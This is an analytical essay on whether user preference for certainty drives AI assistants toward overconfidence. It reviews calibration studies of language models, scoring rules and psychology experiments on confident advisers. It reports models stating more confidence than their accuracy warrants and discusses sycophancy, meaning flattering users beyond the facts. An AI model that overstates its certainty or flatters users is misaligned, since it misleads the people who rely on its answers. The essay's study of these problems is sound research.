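# Does Demand for Confident Answers Push AI Assistants Toward Overconfidence?

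## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer systems that answer people in ordinary language. People ask them about tax returns, medicines, homework and faulty code, as they would ask a human adviser, and both are sometimes wrong. An assistant can indicate how far to trust an answer with a number ("70% sure"), a word such as "probably", or its tone. Stated confidence is how sure an adviser or assistant says it is or sounds. Overconfidence is stated confidence higher than accuracy warrants.

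Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on questions ranging from science trivia to law-school logic problems, and asked for a probability with each answer. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that input from a model made people's answers more accurate but also more than doubled their overconfidence in those answers.

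One proposed cause of overconfidence in AI assistants is demand. People often trust advisers who sound certain, and the companies that sell assistants compete for people's approval, so they may end up selling assistants that sound certain. Michael and colleagues suggest that if users prefer confident assurance, training on human feedback may teach a model to report more confidence. This argument depends on whether users do have that preference, and even more on the steps that come after it.

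### How developers make an assistant

A developer first trains a large neural network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. Next, people compare alternative answers and pick the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it usually involves a reward model (a separate model, trained on those choices, whose scores stand in for human judgement). Developers also train on problems with checkable answers, and some write a description of the conduct they want and use it to create and grade training examples. Staff then test candidate versions, often on question sets that may or may not deduct marks for wrong answers. Finally, the company releases a version, watches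 how people use it and starts on the next one. Customers' tastes have little influence on the text-prediction stage but can affect the model at several points afterwards.

### The claim as a chain

The claim has three parts, each of which needs its own evidence: listeners reward certainty, sellers compete for listeners, and training, tests and product decisions lead assistants to express the certainty that listeners reward.

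To reward certainty itself, listeners must favour the more confident of two equally accurate advisers. The underlying habit is treating a speaker's confidence as evidence of accuracy or knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. This habit is often sensible. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, answers given with higher confidence were more likely to be right, so a user who paid attention to the confidence numbers would have done better than one who ignored them. But the claim requires listeners to keep rewarding confidence even when it exceeds accuracy. It also requires them to treat a machine roughly as they treat a person, which nobody should take for granted.

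Competition pushes assistants toward overconfidence only if users reward confident answers with subscriptions, use or good ratings, and if that reward is large enough to matter alongside their other reasons for choosing an assistant. People also choose assistants for price, speed, ability and habit, or because an employer has already paid for one. A seller might gain more by making its assistant right more often than by making it sound surer. Competition can also discourage overconfidence, because rivals have good reason to publicise an assistant's confident mistakes.

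The last link, from market demand to the assistant's behaviour, can form without anyone deciding that an assistant should be overconfident. It is enough for people comparing answers to favour the more confident one, for a test to give no credit for "I don't know", or for a product team to keep whichever version users rate more highly. The pursuit of approval can have other effects too, including sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts support. Evidence of sycophancy is at best indirect evidence of overconfidence, because an assistant can flatter a user in tentative language or contradict one with complete but unjustified confidence.

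Several forces could keep demand for confident answers from making assistants overconfident. Customers may discover a wrong answer (a noticed error) and hold it against the adviser. Professional buyers, such as hospitals, banks and law firms, may create a counter-demand by preferring, and perhaps paying for, an assistant that admits what it does not know. Courts and regulators may make confident mistakes expensive.

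### Calibration and the kinds of overconfidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated assistant makes claims with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Michael and colleagues measure overconfidence on a set of questions as average confidence minus average accuracy, which gives the nine-point gap reported above. Overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others, so they also group answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the sizes of those gaps. This average is called expected calibration error.

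Good advice requires more than good calibration. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) therefore describes the forecaster's goal as sharpness subject to calibration, which means that forecasts should be definite while remaining calibrated. An assistant that hedged every sentence equally would lack sharpness, and users could reasonably find it irritating.

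Measured overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. To test this, Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and minimum age, asked them to guess the age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. They took the real probability from official life tables. On the hard version, with a margin of one year, the models were far too confident, stating 34.2% when the real probability was 9.6%. On the easy version, with a margin of twenty years, the same models were not confident enough, stating 80.5% when the real probability was 92.0%. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' confidence changes little with the difficulty of the task.

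This pattern, the hard–easy effect, is well known in the psychology of human judgement, and its simplest explanation doesn't involve user demand. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence, and the result is overconfidence. Finding that assistants are overconfident on a deliberately difficult test is therefore only weak evidence for the demand explanation. Stronger evidence would be a difference in stated confidence on the same questions between assistants (or versions of one assistant) that differ in their exposure to what users like. Confidence does differ between models. On the life-expectancy test, the five models that their makers market as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, averaged 53.5% confidence and a score of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence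 and a score of 52.8%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are best read as proof that calibration can vary a great deal among products on sale at the same time.

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three meanings that "overconfidence" has had in psychology. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one actually did, as when a student who got three quiz questions right believes she got five. Overplacement is an exaggerated belief that one is better than other people, as when a student thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's belief is correct. In earlier studies, people had to give a range that they were 90% sure contained some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, and the ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

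These forms of overconfidence do not rise and fall together. Moore and Healy had 82 participants take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes and predict their own scores and another participant's. On hard quizzes, participants overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points on average but placed themselves too low relative to others. On easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their scores and placed themselves too high. Excess precision appeared at every level of difficulty. Ranges given with 90.5% confidence contained the actual score 73.1% of the time.

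For AI assistants, the relevant kind of overconfidence is excess certainty about an answer. Moore and Healy point out that overestimation and excess precision are the same thing when a study asks "how sure are you that this answer is correct?" Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur is also overestimating their chance of having answered that question correctly. Most tests of assistants ask for confidence in this way, so these tests can't be used to distinguish the two. The distinction doesn't matter to a user deciding whether to rely on an answer. Overplacement, such as a company's boast that its model beats all others, is a separate subject.

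### Honest reports and the surest voice

Whether an adviser benefits from reporting its real confidence depends on how the listener scores its answers. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters might adjust their forecasts to suit the system that graded them. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score that removes this incentive. In its simplest form, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false.

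Take an adviser who is right 70% of the time and knows it. If it reports 70%, then on the 70% of occasions when it is right the penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and on the other 30% the penalty is 0.7² = 0.49. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the adviser reports 100% instead, it pays nothing when it is right and a full point when it is wrong, for an expected penalty of 0.30. Exaggeration makes it worse off. More generally, when the true probability is p and the report is q, the expected penalty is

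p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is uncertainty the adviser cannot reduce. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". His scores are twice as large as the ones here because he added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so a constant 30% forecast scores 0.42 where it rains three times in ten.

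Gneiting and Raftery define a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster can never expect to score better than by reporting her true belief, and strictly proper if she should expect every other report to score worse. The squared-error score is strictly proper, but some natural-looking alternatives are not. Suppose the adviser's score is the probability it placed on whatever turned out to be true. If it is 70% sure of an answer, it gets 0.58 on average by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%, so it should always claim certainty in its best guess.

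A customer who always picks the most confident adviser penalizes honest uncertainty even more. If two advisers are each right 70% of the time, but one says "70%" and the other says "certainly", the customer hires the second every time. The adviser's reward rises with stated confidence whether or not the answer is right, whereas under Brier's score the reward also depends on the outcome.

Real customers fall somewhere in between. Suppose that claiming certainty instead of 70% brings the adviser extra business worth g per question. The adviser is wrong on 30% of questions, customers notice a fraction n of those errors, and each noticed error costs the adviser L more after a certain answer than after a tentative one. Exaggeration pays whenever g is greater than 0.3 × n × L. If customners notice every error, L must be at least about 3.3 times g to remove the incentive to exaggerate. If they notice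 one error in ten, L must be at least about 33 times g. Professional buyers who check answers raise n, and legal liability raises L, so either might break the chain. Where customers cannot check answers and nobody can sue, little discourages exaggeration.

A proper score rewards honesty, though, and an honest prediction can still be poorly calibrated. Moore and Healy paid participants for their predictions by a squared-error rule and told them that honest guesses would earn the most, but the participants were still too certain. An assistant's overconfidence could likewise come from a poor estimate of its own accuracy, without any pressure to exaggerate.

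AI companies publish standards that lean towards honest reporting. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). Because the ranking has no numbers, users, graders and companies could all accept it and still disagree about when an assistant should sound sure. If an assistant has a 70% chance of being right, hedging is the better policy only if the gap in value between a hedged and a confident wrong answer is more than 7/3 times the gap between a confident and a hedged right answer.

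### Hedges, abstentions and safety disclaimers

People who complain about "caveats" in AI answers often group together things that relate to calibration in quite different ways. Suppose a user asks whether a certain medicine interacts with grapefruit juice.

- A hedge tells the listener that the answer may be wrong: "It probably does, but I'm not sure."
- An abstention declines to answer for lack of knowledge: "I don't know whether it does."
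- A safety disclaimer attaches a warning or moral caution: "Always speak to a doctor before you change your medication."

The disclaimer doesn't indicate whether the answer is true, because an assistant could add it to a certain claim or a wild guess. A company that removes disclaimers because users find them tiresome, or adds them for legal protection, therefore doesn't change how well calibrated its assistant is. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its assistant, treats calibration and disclaimers separately. Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Another passage lists needless warnings, disclaimers and caveats among the habits that make Claude "more annoying and less useful".

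Hedges and abstentions also need to be treated differently. OpenAI suggests "I think" or "It might be" when the assistant has a leading guess that could well be wrong, and "I don't know" when it has no leading guess. One of its examples concerns an MD5 hash, a 32-character string that a computer calculates from a piece of text and that nobody could guess. If the assistant hasn't memorised the hash, OpenAI wants it to say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can calculate it. Inventing a hash is still a violation if the assistant puts "I believe" in front of it.

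ChatGPT displays a blanket notice that it "can make mistakes", and other assistants display similar ones. The notice is true, but it is the same under every answer, so it cannot help a user tell doubtful answers from reliable ones.

Most calibration studies ask models for percentages, but OpenAI tells its assistant by default to express uncertainty in conversational language and to avoid numbers unless the user or developer asks for them. Michael and colleagues encountered this mismatch in 54 cases where a model answered with something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". They had no rule for scoring such replies and left them out.

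## How listeners judge advisers who sound certain

Psychologists were studying whether people favour overconfident advisers well before ChatGPT was released. Their most useful experiments vary an adviser's confidence while holding accuracy fixed.

### The confidence heuristic

Paul Price and Eric Stone named the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident, who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes how the design kept the advisers' accuracy equal. They always agreed on the direction of each stock, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points, giving an 80% chance of a rise when the other gave 65%. The students also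 saw whether each stock rose or fell. Both advisers got the direction right for 18 of 24 stocks.

Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an announcement from Wake Forest University, Stone's employer. The students thought he knew more. In the third experiment, his confidence also raised their estimate of how many stocks he had called correctly, although both advisers had the same total.

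Oddly, feedback on every stock did not stop the students from doing this. Sah and colleagues suggest that the overconfident adviser could have looked more accurate to anyone who judged one stock at a time, and the squared-error penalty from the previous section shows how. Suppose, to simplify, that the moderate adviser always gives 75% to the direction both advisers favour and the overconfident one always gives 90%. On the 18 stocks that go the expected way, the moderate adviser's penalty is 0.0625 and the overconfident adviser's is only 0.01. On the other six, the penalties are 0.5625 and 0.81. The moderate adviser has the lower average penalty, 0.1875 against 0.21, but the overconfident adviser has the lower penalty on three-quarters of the stocks. A student would have had to keep a running score to notice the problem, and apparently had no financial incentive to get the answer right.

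It is sensible to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge when more confident advisers tend to know more. In earlier experiments, advisers expressed the confidence they felt, which often correlated with accuracy, and Sah and colleagues accept that listeners may have been right to follow it. In some of those experiments, advisers also earned more when their listeners answered correctly, and both sides knew this. Many professional advisers are instead paid when a client buys or follows the advice, whether or not it is accurate. These advisers risk little income by sounding certain, so their confidence is less informative.

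Confidence can also become a poor guide to accuracy without any dishonesty. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe a police officer telling a hesitant witness that she has clearly picked the right person from a line-up. The comment raises her confidence but doesn't improve her memory. At the trial, the jury sees an honest witness confidently identify the wrong person, without the hesitation that might have warned them.

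### When listeners learn of an error

In one of the two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues gave 103 participants conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. At first, the participants found the confident witness more credible. After they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the participants found the unsure witness more credible.

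Both witnesses had made a mistake, so accuracy alone cannot explain the reversal. Confidence alone cannot explain it either, because listeners who relied only on confidence would have stayed with the confident witness. In *The Benefits of Knowing What You Know* (2008), MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney again had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to an accident, and again found that credibility depended on calibration. They propose that people presume an informant is well calibrated until they have evidence on the matter, which makes confidence persuasive at first. A confident error does more damage because it undermines that presumption.

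These cases were hypothetical, and the error in them was impossible to miss. Sah and colleagues tested listeners who had something to gain from good advice, and varied how easily they could check it. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by assigning probabilities to ten-pound bands. They then saw which band a fictional adviser had chosen and could revise their guess. Better guesses earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and unsure ones 30%. Whether confident or unsure, each adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them.

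In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. Confidence raised the credibility of accurate advisers and lowered that of inaccurate ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave accurate advisers an average rating of 4.00 if they had sounded confident and 3.67 if they had not. Inaccurate advisers averaged 2.23 if they had sounded confident and 2.84 if they had not. The adviser's accuracy affected how far participants moved their own guesses towards the advice, but confidence had no reliable effect.

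The second experiment divided 377 people into three groups. One group again got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy and again rated confident but wrong advisers lowest. This time, the group rated accurate but unsure advisers almost as highly as accurate and confident ones (4.27 against 4.41).

A second group got no feedback, so they couldn't tell good advisers from bad. They rated confident advisers 3.54 and unsure ones 3.20. Confidence affected their behaviour more than their ratings. On average, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's answer and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's. That is reasonable if they took both advisers at their word, since 95% is a much stronger claim than 30%, but it also lets advisers gain influence by exaggerating. The group was still somewhat wary. Listeners rated a confident adviser with an unknown record well below one they could see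 was accurate, yet followed both about equally.

Participants in the third group could earn at most two lottery tickets per photograph, and could buy feedback on a photograph for one ticket. Fewer than half (44%) bought any. Participants with an unsure adviser bought feedback on an average of 1.58 of the five photographs, compared with 0.63 for those with a confident adviser. Confident advisers were also more persuasive. Participants moved 77% of the way toward a confident adviser's answer and 54% of the way toward an unsure adviser's.

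This last result makes the incentive to exaggerate stronger than the break-even calculation in the previous section implied. That calculation assumed that customers notice a fixed share of errors, but here the rate of checking fell from about 32% of answers to about 13% when the adviser sounded sure. If the adviser is again wrong 30% of the time and customers check 32% of answers, exaggeration stops being profitable once the extra penalty for a noticed error is about 11 times the extra business that certainty brings per question. If they check 13%, the penalty has to be at least 26 times that extra business.

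The confident but inaccurate adviser in Sah and colleagues' study was an extreme case, 95% sure and wrong five times in a row. Price and Stone's adviser was right three times in four and overconfident by 15 points, and students who saw every outcome still preferred him. Sah and colleagues suggest that he may not have been overconfident enough for listeners to notice, and that moderate overconfidence may therefore benefit an adviser. The nine-point gap that Michael and colleagues measured in language models is much closer to Price and Stone's case. Feedback probably protects listeners better from extreme overconfidence than from moderate overconfidence.

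### Confidence shown by manner

People also convey confidence through posture, eye contact and tone of voice. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared this nonverbal confidence with confidence put into words. In the first experiment, 444 online participants chose a partner for a task in which the partner would guess emotions from photographs of faces. The partner's score would affect the participant's own chance of winning $50. Half of the participants read how well two candidates thought they had done in a practice round. The confident candidate claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people, while the cautious one thought he had probably scored below average. The other participants watched videos in which the candidates talked about their backgrounds. The confident candidate stretched his arms across the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly,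 while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly.

Before they knew any scores, 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers chose the confident candidate. The researchers then told everyone that both candidates had scored below average. After that, 60% of readers chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of viewers still chose the confident one. Two further experiments had similar results, one with female candidates and 311 participants, the other with 256 students, half of whom met the candidates in person. In both, more than 60% of readers eventually chose the cautious candidate, while about 65% of those who had seen the candidates stayed with the confident one.

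In the experiment with face-to-face meetings, 63% of readers chose the cautious candidate even though both candidates turned out to be average and he had undersold himself. This suggests that readers were not simply rewarding him for correctly predicting a poor score.

Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability, because a man who sits expansively and speaks firmly hasn't said anything that a test score can disprove. When both candidates later denied having been confident, 462 new participants rated the confident candidate's believability at 3.63 out of 6 if he had shown confidence through his manner, and 2.33 if he had stated it. A further experiment removed the deniability. Participants all watched the same videos of men tapping at a tablet, one nodding and fluent, the other hesitant. Some believed that the men were taking the practice test, and others that they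 were rating products online. After hearing that both men had done badly on the test, 63% of those who thought the videos showed product ratings still chose the confident man, compared with 47% of those who thought the videos showed the test.

Most of these experiments concern boasts about being better than others, which the previous section called overplacement and set aside. The last one is closer to excess certainty about an answer. In it, 302 students judged two business advisers, each of whom made one good decision and one bad one. When the confident adviser had also stated his confidence in writing, the share who thought him the better adviser fell from 71% to 42% once the outcomes were known. When students had watched the advisers with the sound off, it fell from 73% to 56%. The final choices did not differ reliably between conditions, but the ratings did, in the same direction as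 before. An assured tone therefore seems safer for an adviser than saying "I'm 95% sure". A flat statement of fact gives less protection than tone does, because it can turn out false.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Price and Stone's students seem to give advisers a reason to exaggerate. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons challenged that reading in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). They suspected that listeners minded advisers who were unsure of themselves, but not advisers who were quite sure that the outcome was uncertain. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice and then predicted uncertain events, mostly baseball and basketball games. They earned more for correct predictions. The advice on these games was always good, because it came from betting markets, but the wording varied.

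In the research described in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. The results depend heavily on wording, and the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) quotes them at length.

| What the adviser said | Rating compared with the same advice stated flatly |
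|---|---|
| "I am not sure but…" | Lower |
| The team "will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am X% confident that…" | About the same |
| A range of points instead of a single figure | No lower |
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Higher |

When Gaertig and Simmons asked participants to choose between two advisers, most chose the one who admitted uncertainty. When the first adviser gave a flat prediction and the second gave an approximate chance, 82.4% chose the second, compared with only 16.2% when the second gave the flat prediction. When participants made their own predictions, they were no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice. Gaertig and Simmons concluded that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident.

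That conclusion is stronger than their results support. "Probably", one of the most common hedges, lowered ratings, while "more likely to win", which means nearly the same thing, did not. Advisers who use ordinary language could easily pick a phrase that lowers their ratings. OpenAI's default preference for conversational hedges over percentages therefore favours some of the less popular wordings, at least if people judge machines the same way, which the next section covers.

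The choice of task also matters. Baseball fans know that nobody can be sure of tonight's result, so a flat prediction may sound foolish, and a bettor learns more from "57%" than from "the Cubs will win." People liked uncertain advice more when the stated probability was higher. They also had only a bonus payment at stake. A patient waiting for a diagnosis has much more to lose and may not find out for a long time whether the doctor was right, so the sports results are a poor guide to how patients judge doctors.

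A later and larger set of experiments, reported in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), measured whether people act on advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made a forecast, saw someone else's, and in most studies then chose which of the two would determine their bonus. The forecasts were about sports in ten studies, deaths from COVID-19 in one, and the preferences of other survey respondents in one. Some participants saw only a best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

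In 11 of the 12 studies, people leaned towards an adviser's forecast more often when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The pattern did not depend on the width of the interval, the quality of the advice or whether people knew the adviser's record. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a forecaster who claims to know exactly what will happen may not be credible, and that an interval shows people when their own guess is far off.

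The design limits what these studies can show about demand for certainty. The version without an interval still called its number a "best prediction", so no participant heard an adviser claim to be certain. Participants also chose between the advice and their own forecast, with no rival adviser available. When advisers compete for listeners, as they did in Radzevick and Moore's advice markets, listeners are more likely to choose the one who gives the more precise estimate.

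Results for published statistics are similar to those for sports forecasts. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) showed people numbers on their own, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that the figure was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, especially when it was in words. Gaertig and Simmons report that the study found no evidence that a range or interval reduced trust in the scientific source. Readers don't seem to take a published margin of error as a sign of incompetence.

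### Doubt about the world and doubt about oneself

To reconcile the conflicting experiments, Rude (2023) predicts that giving a range will help an expert's credibility when the outcome seems random and may hurt it when the answer seems knowable. Nobody can be certain about the result of a game that hasn't been played, but a good pharmacist ought to know whether a medicine interacts with grapefruit juice, so an adviser who hedges about it may look ignorant. The prediction still needs evidence, but it fits how people talk. They tend to say "there's a 90% chance" about events that depend on luck, and "I'm 90% sure" about facts they might have wrong. In Gaertig and Simmons's sports studies, the first kind of phrase raised ratings and the second left them unchanged.

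Research on business leaders makes a related distinction between an uncertain situation and an uncertain boss. The first two studies in *When leaders disclose uncertainty* found that leaders came across better when they described the situation as uncertain than when they described themselves that way. That advantage disappeared in the third study, in which 217 participants said what a chief executive should do when it was unclear which of two options was better. When the uncertainty lay in the situation, 67% wanted the executive to be open about it. When the executive personally was unsure, 58% wanted openness, which is not reliably different from either an even split or the 67%. Participants also regarded either kind of uncertainty as a valid reason to gather more information before choosing, so admitting doubt need not make a leader look less competent.

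The same rule may apply to claims of certainty. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* is both the title and the finding of a 2024 paper on the wording of certainty. A speaker who mentions herself draws attention to the possibility that she is wrong.

Evidence on which listeners prefer confident advisers is inconsistent. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself is highly certain. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, students who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, tended to like the overconfident adviser more. Both findings could be true, since enjoying thinking and being reflective are different traits, but together they make it unsafe to assume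 that educated or thoughtful customers will resist overconfidence.

Some listeners want a single confident figure for practical reasons. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice*, whose author prepares population projections for local councils, reports that planners usually ask for one number per year, partly because they would otherwise have to explain the uncertainty to elected politicians. The planners know the number is uncertain. Experiments on trust would miss this demand, since planners may trust a range and still prefer a single number.

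The evidence supports a narrower version of the claim that listeners demand confident answers. Listeners penalise an adviser who seems unsure of herself, and some penalise a casual "probably". They do not generally penalise a probability or a range, and often prefer one when a question is obviously open, so an honest adviser can lose little by stating doubt firmly and in numbers. There is less evidence on questions with knowable answers, where expressing doubt may well hurt an adviser more. Overconfidence still helps advisers most when listeners never learn the outcome. When listeners do learn it, an explicit and badly mistaken claim can hurt an adviser more than confidence had helped, but they may forgive a confident manner and overlook a claim that was only somewhat too strong.

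## What competition does to advisers, forecasters and pundits

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided how confident each adviser would be, but working advisers choose for themselves, often while competing with a rival for the same customer. Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore put people in that position in three experiments on buying and selling advice, reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011).

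### Selling advice with and without rivals

Moore presented what appears to be an early version of this work at a conference in 2009. According to Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a blog post that reproduces a *New Scientist* report on the talk, volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers, who gave probabilities for different weight ranges. In an example from Ariely (2009), *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*, one adviser gives a 70% chance that the person weighs 170 to 179 pounds and a 15% chance for each neighbouring range, while a more confident adviser gives 170 to 179 pounds a 100% chance.

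Buyers saw each adviser's confidence percentages before they chose, but not the weights those percentages referred to, so they couldn't judge whether 170 pounds, for example, looked right for the man in the picture. Apart from what they had learned in earlier rounds, they had little except stated confidence to base their choice on.

More confident advisers had more buyers from the start. Over successive rounds, advisers concentrated their percentages on fewer ranges, and their advice became more precise without becoming more accurate. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but confidence attracted more buyers than a bad record drove away.

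In the second experiment, each adviser had no rivals and one customer, who could buy the advice or go without. Advisers were still overconfident, and overconfidence still helped them sell, but it no longer grew from round to round. Competition therefore increased overconfidence but was not its only cause. An adviser with three rivals has to sound surer than all of them, not just sure enough to be worth the price, and this gets harder as the rivals start to exaggerate too.

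Competition increased overconfidence even when advisers differed in quality, as they did in Radzevick and Moore's third experiment. Those differences meant that confidence could have helped buyers find the best adviser, but any adviser could offer a narrow spread, whatever they knew.

Buyers in this market were more forgiving than Sah and colleagues' participants, perhaps because ordinary volunteers who act as advisers usually have mixed records, which are harder to judge than an unbroken run of failures. Buyers also couldn't see the advice until they had bought it. That is a fair model of hiring a consultant, but a poor one of reading a newspaper column or trying a free service before paying for it.

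The extra confidence could be sincere or calculated. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) point out that advisers, like people in general, trust their own estimates too much, so some overconfident advice is honest. They add that advisers may overclaim knowingly, because they expect to benefit from it or expect that admitting uncertainty would hurt them. They cite Van Zant's finding that advisers inflate their confidence for an audience. An adviser's private overconfidence should be about the same with or without rivals, so the increase under competition looks more like deliberate exaggeration.

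### Why a fair score does not protect a contest

Advisers paid for accuracy under the squared-error penalty described earlier expect to do best by reporting their true beliefs. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler, shows that this incentive for honesty fails when forecasters paid by a proper scoring rule also care about how they perform relative to a rival. In the paper's model, such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than those they believe.

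A simplified case with invented numbers shows why. Two forecasters both believe the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and one reports 70%. If the other does the same, they tie. If she reports 71%, she gets the better score whenever it rains, so she has a 70% chance of winning outright. Her expected penalty rises by only (0.71 − 0.70)², or 0.0001, so almost any prize for winning makes the exaggeration worthwhile.

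The rival can then reply with 72%, and the two can keep outbidding each other up to 100%. Suppose the prize is worth B points, on the same scale as the penalty, and the two split it if they tie. If both report 100%, each expects half the prize and an average penalty 0.09 higher than for an honest report. Either could go back to 70% and avoid the extra 0.09, but would then win only if it stayed dry, which has a 30% chance. Staying at 100% is better if 0.5B − 0.09 is greater than 0.3B, that is, if B is above 0.45. A prize a little over twice an honest forecaster's average penalty of 0.21 is therefore enough to keep both reporting 100%, even though both believe the chance of rain is 70%.

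Rewarding forecasters by rank gives them a reason to exaggerate. If their reward depended on the gap between their scores, neither would have that reason, because a forecaster cannot change her rival's score and does best by improving her own. A customer who hires one adviser or subscribes to one AI assistant rewards rank, because whoever comes first gets the whole sale even if the runner-up was nearly as good.

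Lichtendahl and Winkler also show how a decision maker can revise the probabilities that competing forecasters report. A decision maker who knows that a forecaster reports 80% whenever they believe 70% can change the 80% back to 70%. This works only if different beliefs produce different reports. If the forecaster reports 100% both when they believe 70% and when they believe 95%, the decision maker can't tell from the report which one they believe.

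### How reputation can restrain a forecaster

A forecaster who wants to stay in business also has a reputation to protect. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) combines contests and reputation in a single economic model. The two incentives can push forecasts in opposite directions.

Suppose, to take another invented case, that everyone expects inflation of 2%, while one forecaster's own research points to 4%. She gives the two figures equal weight, so her honest forecast is 3%. Her clients will later judge her research by comparing her forecast with actual inflation. If they assume she reports honestly, they will infer from a forecast of 3% that her research pointed to 4%. But she expects inflation to be 3%, so she would look better informed if clients thought her research had pointed to 3%. She therefore announces 2.5%, which is what an honest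 forecaster would announce if her research pointed to 3%. Her concern for her reputation has moved her forecast away from her own finding and towards the common view.

Clients who understand this incentive will allow for it. The forecaster then gains nothing by shading her number, but she can't convey her exact belief either, and her forecasts become vaguer. In a contest with one prize, she would instead move her forecast away from everyone else's. If she predicts 2% inflation like many others and is right, she has to share the prize, but if she predicts 4% and is right, she may win it alone.

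The restraint in this model discourages unusual forecasts, but a forecaster can still be badly calibrated by repeating the common view with far too much certainty. That restraint also depends on clients comparing forecasts with results. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani) tested the theory in a laboratory, with evaluators who checked each report against the outcome. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators expected honesty. The experiment only partly supports the theory, because it also produced two patterns that the standard version does not predict.

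*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports laboratory experiments in which advisers could gain by giving biased advice. The researchers found little self-serving bias when advisers built up reputations and clients used them to choose whom to hire. This fits the hope that competition rewards advisers with good records. The experiments studied self-serving advice, though, and an adviser can overstate certainty without slanting the advice. When the researchers introduced disclosure, a common remedy for conflicts of interest, advisers did start to give self-serving advice, in a form that clients found hard to detect and therefore hard to punish through reputation.

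### Ten sales, an invented example

How many mistakes must customers notice before honest advisers outcompete overconfident ones? The invented example below is meant to show which facts about a market matter most.

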